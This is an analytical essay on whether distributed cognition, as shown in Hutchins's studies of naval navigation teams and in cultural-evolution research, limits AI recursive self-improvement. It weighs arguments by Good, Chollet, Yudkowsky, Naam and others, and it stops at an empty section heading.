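# Whether distributed cognition limits AI self-improvement or only changes what should be measured

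## What distributed cognition claims and why it bears on an intelligence explosion

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies thinking as a process spread across people, tools and practices. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it from the 1980s onwards, largely by watching sailors navigate. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does work that produces better AI, which then does that work better. An intelligence explosion occurs if this loop runs so fast that AI soon far exceeds human ability.

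Forecasts of an intelligence explosion commonly measure a machine's ability against a human being's. If, as distributed cognition claims, much of what we call human ability belongs to crews, laboratories and long traditions of toolmaking, it is not obvious what a machine has to surpass, or how much the whole system improves when one part becomes more capable.

### One position fix

Hutchins began studying navigation teams in 1984 with individuals in mind. He recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that the importance of the team became clear only after a first period at sea. The book's central case is a Navy helicopter carrier, given the pseudonym *Palau*, and its central task is the position fix, the procedure the crew uses to work out where the ship is.

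On a long passage one person usually does this work alone. Close to port, or wherever the ship has little room to manoeuvre, a team takes over, because the computation may then exceed what any individual can manage. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of the book, describe a team of up to ten people that usually repeats the following cycle every three minutes:

1. A crew member announces over the intercom the moment at which to take bearings. A bearing is the compass direction from the ship to a landmark.
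2. Two operators, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already identified. Each looks through an alidade, a sight that shows a compass scale along with the view, and reads off a number.
3. The operators report their numbers over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
4. The recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
5. A plotter sets each bearing on a protractor-like tool called a hoey and draws it as a line on the chart. If a lighthouse bears north-east, for instance, the ship must lie somewhere on a line running south-west from that lighthouse. Where the three lines meet, they enclose a small triangle, and the ship is inside it.

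Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team periodically compares the visual fix with radar and satellite readings. A navigator and an assistant supervise. Senior members may understand every job on the team, but nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment.

The operators' share of the thinking is small. Seifert and Hutchins point out in *Learning from Error* that the person observing a bearing may see it only as three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction. The tools also change the kind of thinking the job needs. Calculating a position from three angles takes trigonometry, but finding it with a chart and a hoey takes lining up an edge and drawing a line. In a passage that the sociologist of science Bruno Latour quotes in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Hutchins holds that such tools amplify none of the user's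 abilities, but instead give the user a different problem that calls on different abilities.

The team is also more reliable than its individual members. Seifert and Hutchins watched crews at work on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, yet the crews caught and corrected virtually all of them before the errors left the team. This was partly because crews plot three lines to locate a ship. Two would be enough, but with a third, a mistake in any line makes the triangle visibly larger. It also helped that sailors take bearings before they move up to plotting, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only checks the computation, though that person could otherwise have been computing and perhaps preventing errors. Seifert and Hutchins observed working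 crews and did not vary the design of the team, so they could explain how errors came to light but not measure how much each safeguard contributed.

### The unit of analysis

Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, calls results such as the ship's position joint accomplishments, "not attributable to any individual". Who computed the position depends on the unit of analysis, the thing whose ability someone wants to describe or measure. That unit can be a sailor, a navigation team or a navy, and for AI it can be a model, a team, a laboratory or an economy.

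*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) draws the boundary of a cognitive process around whatever elements work together to carry it out, wherever those elements are. The paper's example is memory in an airline cockpit, which depends on what the pilots remember, the objects they handle and what they tell one another. A complete theory of one pilot's memory would therefore not explain how memory works in the cockpit as a whole. The paper also says that the boundary of the individual is "sometimes" exactly right.

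In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) later described distributed cognition more modestly, as a way of looking at any cognitive process that itself "makes no empirical claims". A brain is a distributed system of neurons in the same sense that a bridge crew is a distributed system of sailors. Researchers can frame testable hypotheses within this perspective, but no experiment could prove or refute the perspective itself. Deriving a limit on machine intelligence from distributed cognition therefore requires a further claim about how particular systems behave, and that claim needs its own evidence.

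### The charge against classical AI

In the ninth and last chapter of the 1995 book, Hutchins drew one strong conclusion about AI. It was directed against the classical programme in AI and cognitive science, which modelled the mind as a central processor that manipulates strings of symbols according to rules. In *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, a short guide to the chapter for students, Hutchins criticises the field for assuming that sociocultural systems have the same cognitive properties as the people taking part in them, an assumption that led it to put symbols in the head.

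The navigation team shows how the mistake could arise. The team as a whole does perform formal operations on symbols. People take in numbers, transform them by fixed rules, and produce a position. But many of the symbols are on the chart, in the log and on the intercom. An observer who credits the entire performance to the navigator will conclude that the symbols and rules must be in the navigator's head, and will then build a computer on that plan as a model of a mind. Latour points out in Keller and Bazerman's symposium that, on Hutchins's account, a digital computer may describe a sociocultural system quite well but a person poorly.

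Latour also raises an objection that bears directly on AI research. A defender of the traditional view could accept this account of quartermasters, who apply a routine, but reject it for people like Galileo and Mercator, who produced the knowledge behind the routine. Latour thinks Hutchins should have answered with the history of science, in which Latour sees discoveries as the work of laboratories and communities rather than lone minds. That answer depends on other people's studies, not on the study of the *Palau*. Improving an AI system is closer to Galileo's work than to taking a bearing, so the *Palau* study can illustrate a distributed system but cannot settle how research works.

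In *The role of cultural practices in the emergence of modern human intelligence*, Hutchins (2008) warns against crediting an individual with properties that belong to the larger system, or inferring a person's capacities directly from what that person achieves. One example is Dauya, an astronomer in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, who watched for the Pleiades before dawn and told the island's villages when to prepare their gardens. This required Dauya's brain, a beach with a clear view to the east, the uneven spacing of the stars, and a way of reading the sky that had developed over millennia. Hutchins locates the capacity to set the calendar in all of these together.

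In a second example, experimenters taught chimpanzees to associate tokens with the relations "same" and "different". The animals could then match pairs of objects by relation, which infant chimpanzees fail to do even after extensive training. The experimenters inferred that the animals were reasoning with symbols. Hutchins argues that they probably were not, and that their shared practice with humans made it look as if they were. Either way, a new practice changed what the animals could do while their brains stayed the same.

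The 1995 complaint about symbols in the head does not automatically apply to neural networks, because Hutchins has since proposed using generative AI, the family of systems that includes today's language models, to model human thinking. In May 2024 he began a one-month residency at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study with a project on distributed cognition and generative AI. According to Paris IAS's *Edwin Hutchins*, the project would replace the old symbol-manipulating model of what goes on inside a person with one based on generative AI, and would study those internal processes together with the tools, people and practices around them. The abstract of a talk he gave that month, Paris IAS's *Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence*, claims novelty only for the combination of these elements. The project does not forecast how far AI can go.

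### Good's argument

The classic case for an intelligence explosion is a 1965 paragraph by the British mathematician I. J. Good, reprinted in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an entry on a history-of-technology website. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) restates the idea as a succession in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

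The argument compares one machine with one person throughout. Its definition sets the machine against "any man", and its second step treats designing machines as something an individual does. Hutchins's warning applies to that second step. If a laboratory designs AI systems the way a bridge crew fixes a ship's position, a machine could outperform each person in the laboratory without yet outperforming the laboratory as a whole. This gap in the argument may be easy to fill, since a machine that surpasses every individual could presumably take over every individual's job, and there could be many copies of it.

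The charge about symbols, by contrast, does not apply to Good. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good predicts that the first such machine will most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The challenge from distributed cognition is to his unit of analysis, and it applies whatever the machine is made of.

### Stating the question

A little notation makes the disagreement easier to pin down. Write

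P = F(c, n, I, E)

where P is the performance of a whole system and F is whatever rule connects that performance to its sources. A component is one part of the system: a person, an AI model, an instrument or a procedure. In the formula, c and n refer to the components that do the reasoning, the people and AI models, while the tools they use come under E.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the *Palau* | In an AI laboratory |
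|---|---|---|---|
| P | System performance | Accuracy and frequency of fixes | Rate at which better models appear |
| c | Component ability | How well each sailor sights, records or plots | How able each researcher or AI model is |
| n | Number of components | Up to ten people | Researchers plus running copies of models |
| I | Interaction structure: who passes what information to whom, in what order and under what rules | Operator to recorder to plotter, usually every three minutes | How people and AI agents divide, check and hand on work |
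| E | Everything else | Charts, hoey, gyrocompass, naval regulations | Chips, data, software, money, law |

In these terms, Good's paragraph treats P as if it were simply c. Hutchins holds that groups have cognitive properties that depend on their organisation and that nobody could predict from the properties of their members, so two systems with the same c can differ greatly in P. This is a claim about I and E, and it leaves open whether and how P changes when c rises.

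That is the question on which the dispute turns, and it comes in a narrow and a wide form. Suppose component ability rises from c to c′. The narrow form holds the rest of the system still and asks for the size of

F(c′, n, I, E) − F(c, n, I, E).

This is the gain from posting sharper-eyed operators on the *Palau* with the same charts, the same crew size and the same routine. It may be small, because no eyesight corrects a misprinted chart. The wide form lets the system rearrange itself around its better parts and asks for

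F(c′, n′, I′, E′) − F(c, n, I, E).

Navies already reorganize this way, using one navigator or ten depending on how difficult the water is. A much abler navigator might keep working alone right into harbour, or might design a better chart. The two gains can differ greatly, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for the other.

Recursive self-improvement adds a feedback loop. When the system's product is better AI, this round's P helps set the next round's c. The outcome then depends on whether the gains grow or shrink from round to round. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds 20 points. If each gain is larger than the last and the rounds take no longer, ability grows without limit and at an increasing rate.

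The field is divided among three positions. The limit view, which the AI researcher François Chollet argued for in a 2017 essay, is that the distributed nature of intelligence prevents or greatly slows explosive self-improvement by a single AI. On the no-ceiling view, distributed cognition explains how problems get solved but doesn't limit what better components can do. On the collective view, an intelligence explosion is possible, but it would be a growth of societies of minds rather than of a single mind.

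## The view that a single AI is limited by the system around it

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, gave the limit view its best-known statement in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had argued for years that an intelligence explosion was possible, soon replied. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes much of the essay and answers it passage by passage.

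### Chollet's premises

In Chollet's view, people who expect an explosion picture intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve without touching anything else. His case against them runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence depends on its situation. A brain solves problems only together with a body, an upbringing and an environment. Chollet doubts that a human brain transplanted into an octopus would survive for long, and he cites reports that children who grow up outside human society cannot learn to speak even after they return to it.
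2. Most human problem-solving power lies in civilisation's tools and knowledge, such as books, computers, mathematics and the internet. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read.
3. No single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than its own, a premise that Mind Matters (2018) quotes. If superhuman AI arrives, countless people will have built it together. Chollet expects that AI to be no more able than one person to design its own superior.
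4. A better brain is therefore one more component. Civilisation has long used its tools to make better tools, and AI will join that process without changing its character.
5. When one component improves, others become bottlenecks, meaning needed inputs that grow more slowly than the rest and so set the pace of the whole. Smarter parts are also harder to coordinate, and the surrounding world pushes back.

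Chollet concludes that intelligence will go on improving itself at the level of civilisation, at a roughly linear pace. He points out that many things already use their gains to make further gains. Better robots make better robots, empires use conquered territory to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits. In his view, none of them grows exponentially for long, because another part of the system limits its growth.

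He also argues that if the brain determined what a person could achieve, people with the highest IQs would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but mostly they don't. However, the cleverest person alive has a brain of about the same size and speed as everyone else's, and Yudkowsky objects that comparing people within this narrow range tells us little about a mind far outside it.

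Science is better evidence because it is the closest existing thing to a self-improving intelligence, since discoveries yield instruments and methods that help with later discoveries. Chollet judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine has improved linearly for decades. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, an interview excerpt on scientific progress, he treats the growing number of published papers as a measure of the resources science consumes. He attributes the steady pace partly to the accumulation of knowledge, which takes researchers longer to learn and leaves each of them with command of a narrower field.

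Steady output from fast-growing effort suggests that research gets harder, but it doesn't determine how fast progress will be. Suppose that every doubling of research effort buys one step of progress. If effort doubles every 15 years, science takes a step every 15 years, and a graph of its progress is a straight line. If AI made effort double every year, the graph would still be a straight line, but fifteen times as steep. If each step also shortened the time to the next doubling, the line would curve upwards. So the linear progress that Chollet describes would continue at its past pace only if AI left the growth rate of research effort roughly unchanged.

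The premise about single brains also leaves unclear what counts as a single AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in that phrase refers to. Anthropic, for example, announced in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Turning that code into better models still required the company's staff, chips, data and money. On Chollet's account, the laboratory was improving itself and Claude was a component. But a model that runs as thousands of copies, each doing a different job, is more like a workforce than a single brain, and Chollet concedes in his third premise that a large enough workforce can build something smarter than any of its members.

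### Chollet's later statements

Since 2017 Chollet has concentrated on what intelligence is within one agent. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that covers events up to 2025, he defines intelligence as an efficiency ratio between the information an agent has, from experience and from built-in knowledge, and the range of new situations it can handle. To measure this ratio, a tester fixes what the agent knows and gives it tasks that neither the agent nor its makers could have anticipated. Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, uses small visual puzzles. When OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% in December 2024 at a cost of over $20,000 per puzzle, he praised the result as a breakthrough but counted the expense against it.

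This definition is compatible with the 2017 essay. Someone can measure a sailor's eyesight while believing that finding the ship's position depends mostly on charts and teamwork. But the unit of analysis has changed, and a test designed to exclude outside help cannot show how much that help matters.

In a 2026 post quoted by Towell in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet gave a different reason to expect a limit. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, not building a tower higher. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, little remains to improve, and Chollet thinks humans are already close. Machines will have greater speed, memory and recall, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools. This argument places the limit inside the mind, not in the system around it as the earlier essay did, so it would apply even to an AI that needed no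 surrounding system.

Towell, a software blogger, accepts that efficiency has an upper bound but denies that tools can make up for everything else. A person can store 500 variables in a notebook but think about only around seven of them at once. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on many parts interacting simultaneously. People with supercomputers had worked on that problem for decades without solving it. The example is awkward for Chollet because it suggests that a new kind of component can do what more tools around the old kind could not. But it also fits his older premises rather well, because AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

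Chollet's current research goes further towards self-improving AI than his essay might suggest. The description of a March 2026 episode of the podcast Lightcone presents his laboratory, Ndea, as a new path beyond deep learning. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of the interview, he predicts artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad learning ability of a person) by 2030, and his laboratory aims at recursive self-improvement without human involvement. The summary is poor evidence of his exact words, but if it is broadly right, Chollet now thinks AI can take over much of the work that his essay assigned to civilisation. He could still hold that the resulting progress would be linear.

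### A brain in a vat

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian complex-systems researcher, had reached a narrower conclusion five years before Chollet's essay: superhuman AI could not arise inside a sealed virtual world. His paper *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) replies to Chalmers, who had considered whether people could stay safe by developing such an AI in that kind of world. Heylighen argues that intelligence grows out of rich and continuous exchange with the outside world through the senses and action. He expects superhuman intelligence to appear only in distributed form, as a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies that he calls the Global Brain.

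This argument is strong against a machine sealed off from the world but much weaker against AI as companies build it, which can search the web, run programs and talk to millions of people. Heylighen would need to show that such an AI's contact with the world is still too limited or too slow. The answer probably differs by subject. An AI that studies ageing must wait for animals to age, whereas much of what matters in AI research is other programs, which a machine can run and observe without a body.

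Heylighen denies that superhuman intelligence will be a single machine, not that it is coming. His position is close to the collective view that James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas have since defended.

### Organisations as existing superhuman intelligences

If groups can do what no member can, superhuman intelligences already exist, and their history should show what happens when they try to improve themselves. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made this argument in 2014 in guest posts on the novelist Charles Stross's blog. A chipmaker such as Intel combines tens of thousands of people with a vast number of computers to design processors better than any individual could, and it uses each generation of processors to design the next. This is close to Good's description of an ultraintelligent machine, yet decades of it have brought fast progress but no sudden leap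 beyond human understanding. The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a similar argument in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), stressing that even the most capable company depends on an entire economy for its tools and materials.

The LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* applies the usual case for fearing superintelligence to organisations. The case is that a sufficiently capable intelligence will try to enhance itself and may not share human values. Organisations arguably fit both descriptions, and people have lived with them for centuries.

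Naam added some arithmetic to the analogy. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. The AI can do twice the team's work in the same time. But a mind of level 2 is four times as hard to design as a mind of level 1, so twice the work reaches only level √2, or about 1.4. The AI's first design would be roughly 70% as intelligent as the AI.

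Naam's result depends heavily on his assumptions. If doubling intelligence quadrupled the amount of useful design work, the AI could design another at exactly its own level, and any larger increase would start the self-improvement loop. Naam measures the AI against the entire team, which is the right comparison if a team did the designing. But in his calculation the AI also has no more time than the team had and no copies of itself to share the work.

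Organisations may also be a poor guide to AI because they outperform individuals mainly by combining many people. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that think faster, minds that think better, and collectives that achieve more by combining many minds. Corporations are closest to the third kind, but Bostrom calls a collective superintelligent only if it is far more powerful than any existing group. A company cannot make its engineers think a hundred times faster, or copy its best engineer overnight. Companies therefore provide good evidence about the effects of adding people and tools, but at best indirect evidence about the effects of changing the people themselves.

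Whether Intel improved "without exploding" also depends on what one counts. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is exponential growth, but Intel's ability to run itself did not grow that fast. The second fact matters more for Naam's purpose, because better chips improve only some of the inputs to a chip company's work.

### The collective brain

The best evidence for the premises about tools and shared knowledge comes from research on how human societies accumulate technology. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich review this research in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016). They argue that inventions come less from rare geniuses than from large numbers of people learning from one another, and that most arise through lucky accidents, new combinations of old ideas, and small improvements. The pace of innovation depends on how many people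 are in contact, how faithfully they pass on what they know, and how much their ideas and practices vary. Societies also make their members better thinkers by handing down things like number systems and schooling. In the formula P = F(c, n, I, E), component ability c therefore depends partly on the interaction structure I and the surroundings E.

Henrich had published a model of the process in 2004 to explain the case of Tasmania, where people seem to have lost bone tools, fishing equipment and warm clothing after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. In the model, everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short by an amount α. Copies also vary, with a spread of β, and now and then one turns out better than the original. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

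Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Skill rises only when the population is large enough for occasional improvements to outweigh the usual losses. If α is seven times β, that takes about 620 people. If a harder skill makes α eight times β, it takes about 1,670. Because N enters through a logarithm, growth from a thousand people to a million adds only as much as growth from one person to a thousand.

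The equation supports the limit view by showing how a society of able people can lose skill simply because it is small. AI might differ because an engineer can copy a trained model exactly, which reduces α to zero, and then skill rises in a population of any size.

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested whether larger populations had more complex technology, using ethnographic records of tools for fishing and other marine foraging in ten Pacific island societies. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. However, the sample is small and the pattern has exceptions. Tikopia, with only 1,500 people, had 22 kinds of tool, more than the 19 in the Trobriand Islands, which had about 8,000 people.

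Experiments allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers decide who learns from whom. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna and colleagues had 100 people learn to reproduce an image with unfamiliar editing software, in chains ten generations long. Some learners could consult one person from the previous generation, and others could consult five. By the last generation, the least skilled learner with five teachers did better than the most skilled learner with one. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The larger groups lost less of what they started with and improved on it more often.

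Archaeologists and anthropologists dispute how far such results explain real societies. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits reflect the risks of their environment more than the size of their population, and that Tasmanian technology was adequate for Tasmania. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that the models assume everyone can find and copy the best expert, when in many societies people learn mainly from their parents. They added that studies of hunter-gatherers had mostly found no link between population size and toolkits. Henrich and other defenders replied that what matters is how many people share information, which a census of one group may not capture. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because there is no record of who shared information in prehistoric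 Tasmania.

The experiments show that equally able people achieve quite different things depending on how many others they can learn from. But in all these studies, researchers compare groups that differ in size or connections and whose members are about equally able, so none of the studies estimates what a society would gain from much abler members. The findings also give no reason to expect slow progress from AI as such. If large, well-connected populations innovate faster, a population of a million AI models that share everything they learn might innovate very fast.

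### How much the limit view can conclude

Advocates of the limit view draw conclusions of quite different strength from these premises.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A single AI needs a system around it | Intelligence depends on its situation, and much problem-solving power lies in tools and shared knowledge |
| Its gains will be damped | In addition, AI is one component among several, the others improve more slowly, and AI cannot quickly replace them |
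| No explosion can happen | In addition, the damping outweighs the feedback in the long run, for every possible arrangement of AIs, people and tools |

The navigation crews, the Pacific toolkits and the learning experiments are very good evidence that intelligence needs a system around it, and Heylighen's argument about the vat requires only this claim. But the claim is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because an AI could have the system it needs. Today's models already have data centres, the internet and a well-funded company around them.

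Damping is a claim about rates, and recent writers defend it with evidence about AI itself. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to AI development but that friction will cancel much of the benefit. It argues that the more computing power and agents a laboratory applies to a problem, the more of their work is wasted or duplicated. It also uses Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates from the best current data that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

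Salvaggio reports figures that are consistent with damping. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with coding. METR stressed its uncertainty, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from publication. If these figures are accurate, progress was about twice as fast when AI was writing most of the company's code. That is a considerable acceleration, but much less than the shift to AI-written code might suggest.

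An explosion is still possible if the surrounding system damps each gain. Suppose it cuts the first gain from 10 points to 1. If each later gain is a fifth larger than the one before and the rounds take no longer, ability still grows without limit. To exclude an explosion, Chollet has to show that the gains shrink from round to round, or that the rounds lengthen fast enough to cancel the growth, and that this remains true when AIs take over the slow parts of the system. His premise about single brains doesn't establish this, because civilisation can build something more intelligent than a person, and the premise allows that a large group of AIs could too. He therefore also needs the claim that new bottlenecks always arrive in time, and his evidence for it is the record of science and other human institutions, in which people have always done the thinking.

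In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, published within days of Yudkowsky's reply, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) accepted much of Chollet's reasoning but not the conclusion in Chollet's title. Hutchins drew none of the three conclusions and made no claim about how fast a crew or a community could improve if some of its members were machines.

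## The view that explaining where thinking happens sets no ceiling

Someone who holds the no-ceiling view can accept nearly everything Hutchins observed. The crew of the *Palau* computes the ship's position together, and no sailor could do it alone in crowded water. But they would disagree that this implies anything about a crew with better sailors, or a laboratory with better AI, until someone finds out how the performance of the whole group changes when one part of it improves.

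### The missing premise

Hutchins's account of the crew explains a result by identifying the people, tools and practices that together produce it, but it sets no ceiling on how large the result can become. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins calls the mistake he found in cognitive science a "category error". Correcting that kind of error changes who or what gets the credit for an ability, but not how far the ability can grow.

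Three invented rules for the function F illustrate the gap. Under each rule, a component achieves nothing without the rest of the system, so the ability belongs to the system. The table holds the interaction structure I and the surroundings E at 3 while component ability c rises.

| Rule | P when c = 1 | P when c = 2 | P when c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = c × I | 3 | 6 | 300 |
| P = √c × I | 3 | 4.2 | 30 |
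| P = the smaller of c and E | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only the last rule has a ceiling. Under the square-root rule, performance keeps rising with ability, though it falls further and further behind. The limit view's step from "the system has the ability" to "better components cannot help much" requires the further premise that P barely rises with c, at least once c passes some level.

Chollet supports this premise in a passage that MIRI quotes in its reply. He compares improving an AI's brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which he says does not raise output. That is true if the workers along the belt are already struggling to keep up, but a faster belt helps a great deal if the belt is the slowest part of the factory. Chollet therefore assumes what he needs to establish. Later in the essay he states the premise outright as a factual claim about AI research, writing that human brains "were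 never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

Philosophers also dispute whether groups think at all, but the outcome would not settle whether distributed cognition limits AI self-improvement either. *Recognizing group cognition* reviews studies of group memory and problem-solving and concludes that groups have abilities that depend on their organisation and exceed the sum of their members' abilities. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, replies that when people say a group solved a problem, they need only mean that several individuals brought about the solution, which does not require a group mind. Whichever side is right, a bearing-taker with sharper eyesight would improve the position fix by the same amount. The rule P = c × I even fits the claim of *Recognizing group cognition* rather well, since under that rule performance depends on organisation, and doubling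 the members' ability still doubles performance.

### Communities of simulated minds

Hutchins did vary one part of the formula directly. In chapter 5 of *Cognition in the Wild*, he simulated groups of people as communities of connectionist networks, a small, early kind of neural network. The linked units in each network represent hypotheses about a situation. Compatible hypotheses strengthen one another and incompatible ones suppress one another, so the network settles into one coherent interpretation. Each network has a confirmation bias, because an interpretation that has started to form weakens the effect of evidence against it. Links between the networks represent conversation, and Hutchins calls the strength of these links persuasiveness.

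*The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), a blog post of excerpts from the chapter, includes the main result. Hutchins repeatedly restarted a community of networks, raising the persuasiveness each time. With each increase, the networks settled faster on an interpretation, though not all on the same one, and then responded little to new evidence. He infers that a "megamind" like those in Isaac Asimov's fiction, whose members communicate very richly, would have a worse confirmation bias than any individual. He also cites a 1982 report by Buckhout, who asked groups of witnesses to a crime to agree on a description of the suspect. The groups' descriptions were more complete than individuals' but contained significantly more false details, many of them stereotypes.

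Hutchins concludes that more communication is not always better, which he calls surprising. In terms of the formula, he held the networks' ability fixed, changed I, and found that P changed. This is good evidence that organisation matters, but he kept the components the same, so it cannot be evidence that they don't matter.

The same chapter names three properties of the individual networks that affect which interpretation they reach: how their hypotheses constrain one another, what evidence they have access to, and which hypotheses are active at the start. Communities whose members differ in these ways explore more interpretations, if communication among them is not too rich. Of the three properties, only access to evidence resembles ability, and Hutchins discusses it as a source of variety rather than as something to increase.

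The simulations suggest one way the limit view could be right about a particular group. If persuasiveness is so high that the networks hardly respond to new evidence, better evidence will hardly improve their conclusions. But this limit comes from a setting that Hutchins could lower. An organisation that wanted to benefit from better members could likewise have them reach their own conclusions before they confer.

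In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a hostile 1998 review of the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the simulations add nothing to its argument. His more useful objection here is that how a group can divide up a computation depends on what its members find easy and hard. Navigators use slide rules because few people can work out a sine in their heads, and a crew who could might organise the job quite differently. If so, c and I are not independent, and a change in the members' ability can open up forms of organisation the old members could not have used.

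Shalizi also gives a much larger example, asking why an ordinary American town of 200,000 people can run a hospital, a fire department, banks, factories and universal schooling all at once, when any one of them would have taken the full attention of the ablest Roman governor. His answer, to a first approximation, is "brute force and massive literacy". Teaching nearly everyone to read and write made it possible to staff large bureaucracies, which made society rich enough to keep educating everyone. A defender of the limit view could fairly reply that literacy is itself a practice that societies hand down, and that modern administrators also inherited filing systems, standard forms and centuries of experience. Even so, in this example a society's performance rose enormously after its ordinary members became more capable.

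### The loss of the gyrocompass

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes what the *Palau*'s navigation team did when an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass while the ship was entering a harbour. The gyrocompass, a motor-driven instrument that points to true north, supplied the scale that bearing-takers read through their sights.

Without a gyrocompass, a sailor can still measure the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark. To turn that angle into a line on the chart, someone has to add the ship's heading from a magnetic compass and make two corrections. One is for deviation, the error caused by the ship's own metal. The other is for variation, the local difference between magnetic north and true north. The full sum is

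true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

If the compass reads 20°, the deviation is 2°, the variation is 14° and the landmark lies 45° to the right of the bow, the true bearing is 81°. This arithmetic is easy, but doing it for landmark after landmark on a large ship moving through a harbour is much harder, and the team had to work out who would add which numbers and in what order.

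At first the team searched rather chaotically through different arrangements. It then settled into a stable new one that, in hindsight, looks like the work of a good designer. Hutchins argues that nobody designed the division of labour. Individuals adapted to what seemed to be the demands of their own jobs, and the team had an efficient arrangement before any of them understood it.

The incident is strong evidence for the power of organisation, since the same people recovered from the loss of an important instrument by rearranging their work. It is equally strong evidence that components matter, because losing one disrupted the whole team. The gyrocompass belongs to the surroundings, E, so its failure does not directly measure the effect of abler people, but it does show that this effect depends on the equipment. A sailor's speed at mental addition made little difference to the fix while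 the gyrocompass worked, but fast and accurate addition was one of the things the team most needed after it failed. The amount by which abler people would improve the crew therefore depends on the rest of the system.

According to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, the sailors' overlapping knowledge makes the team "very robust in the face of individual component failure". This redundancy limits the harm from losing a good sailor, but it doesn't show that the team would gain little from an excellent one, as a supporter of the limit view might argue. A spare tyre, similarly, protects a car against punctures but doesn't affect how much faster a better engine would make it.

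### One agent or a hundred

In his 2017 reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky applies the same logic to AI, usually by asking why an argument against superhuman machines doesn't also rule out something that already exists. Chollet says that believers in an intelligence explosion equate intelligence with the ability of "individual" agents, and Yudkowsky first objects that he cannot see what the word "individual" adds. If a large computing system pursues goals coherently as seen from outside, its practical effects are the same whether engineers think of it as one agent or a hundred.

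This answer makes the claim that no *single* AI could improve itself explosively matter much less, because thousands of cooperating copies would do just as well. But Yudkowsky's condition that the system act coherently is demanding, and whether many agents can meet it depends on how they exchange information. Hutchins's highly persuasive networks, for example, agreed quickly with their neighbours but were slow to correct themselves.

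Yudkowsky himself relies on the distinction later in the same reply. He broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies for "shooting themselves in the foot" and doesn't expect a single unified agent to have that problem. So the number of agents does matter to his forecast, because dividing work among them causes losses. The two statements are compatible only if a hundred AI agents can avoid the losses that a hundred officials suffer. That may be true, since AI agents can share information much faster than people can talk, but it needs evidence from teams of AI agents.

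### Chimpanzees, brains and culture

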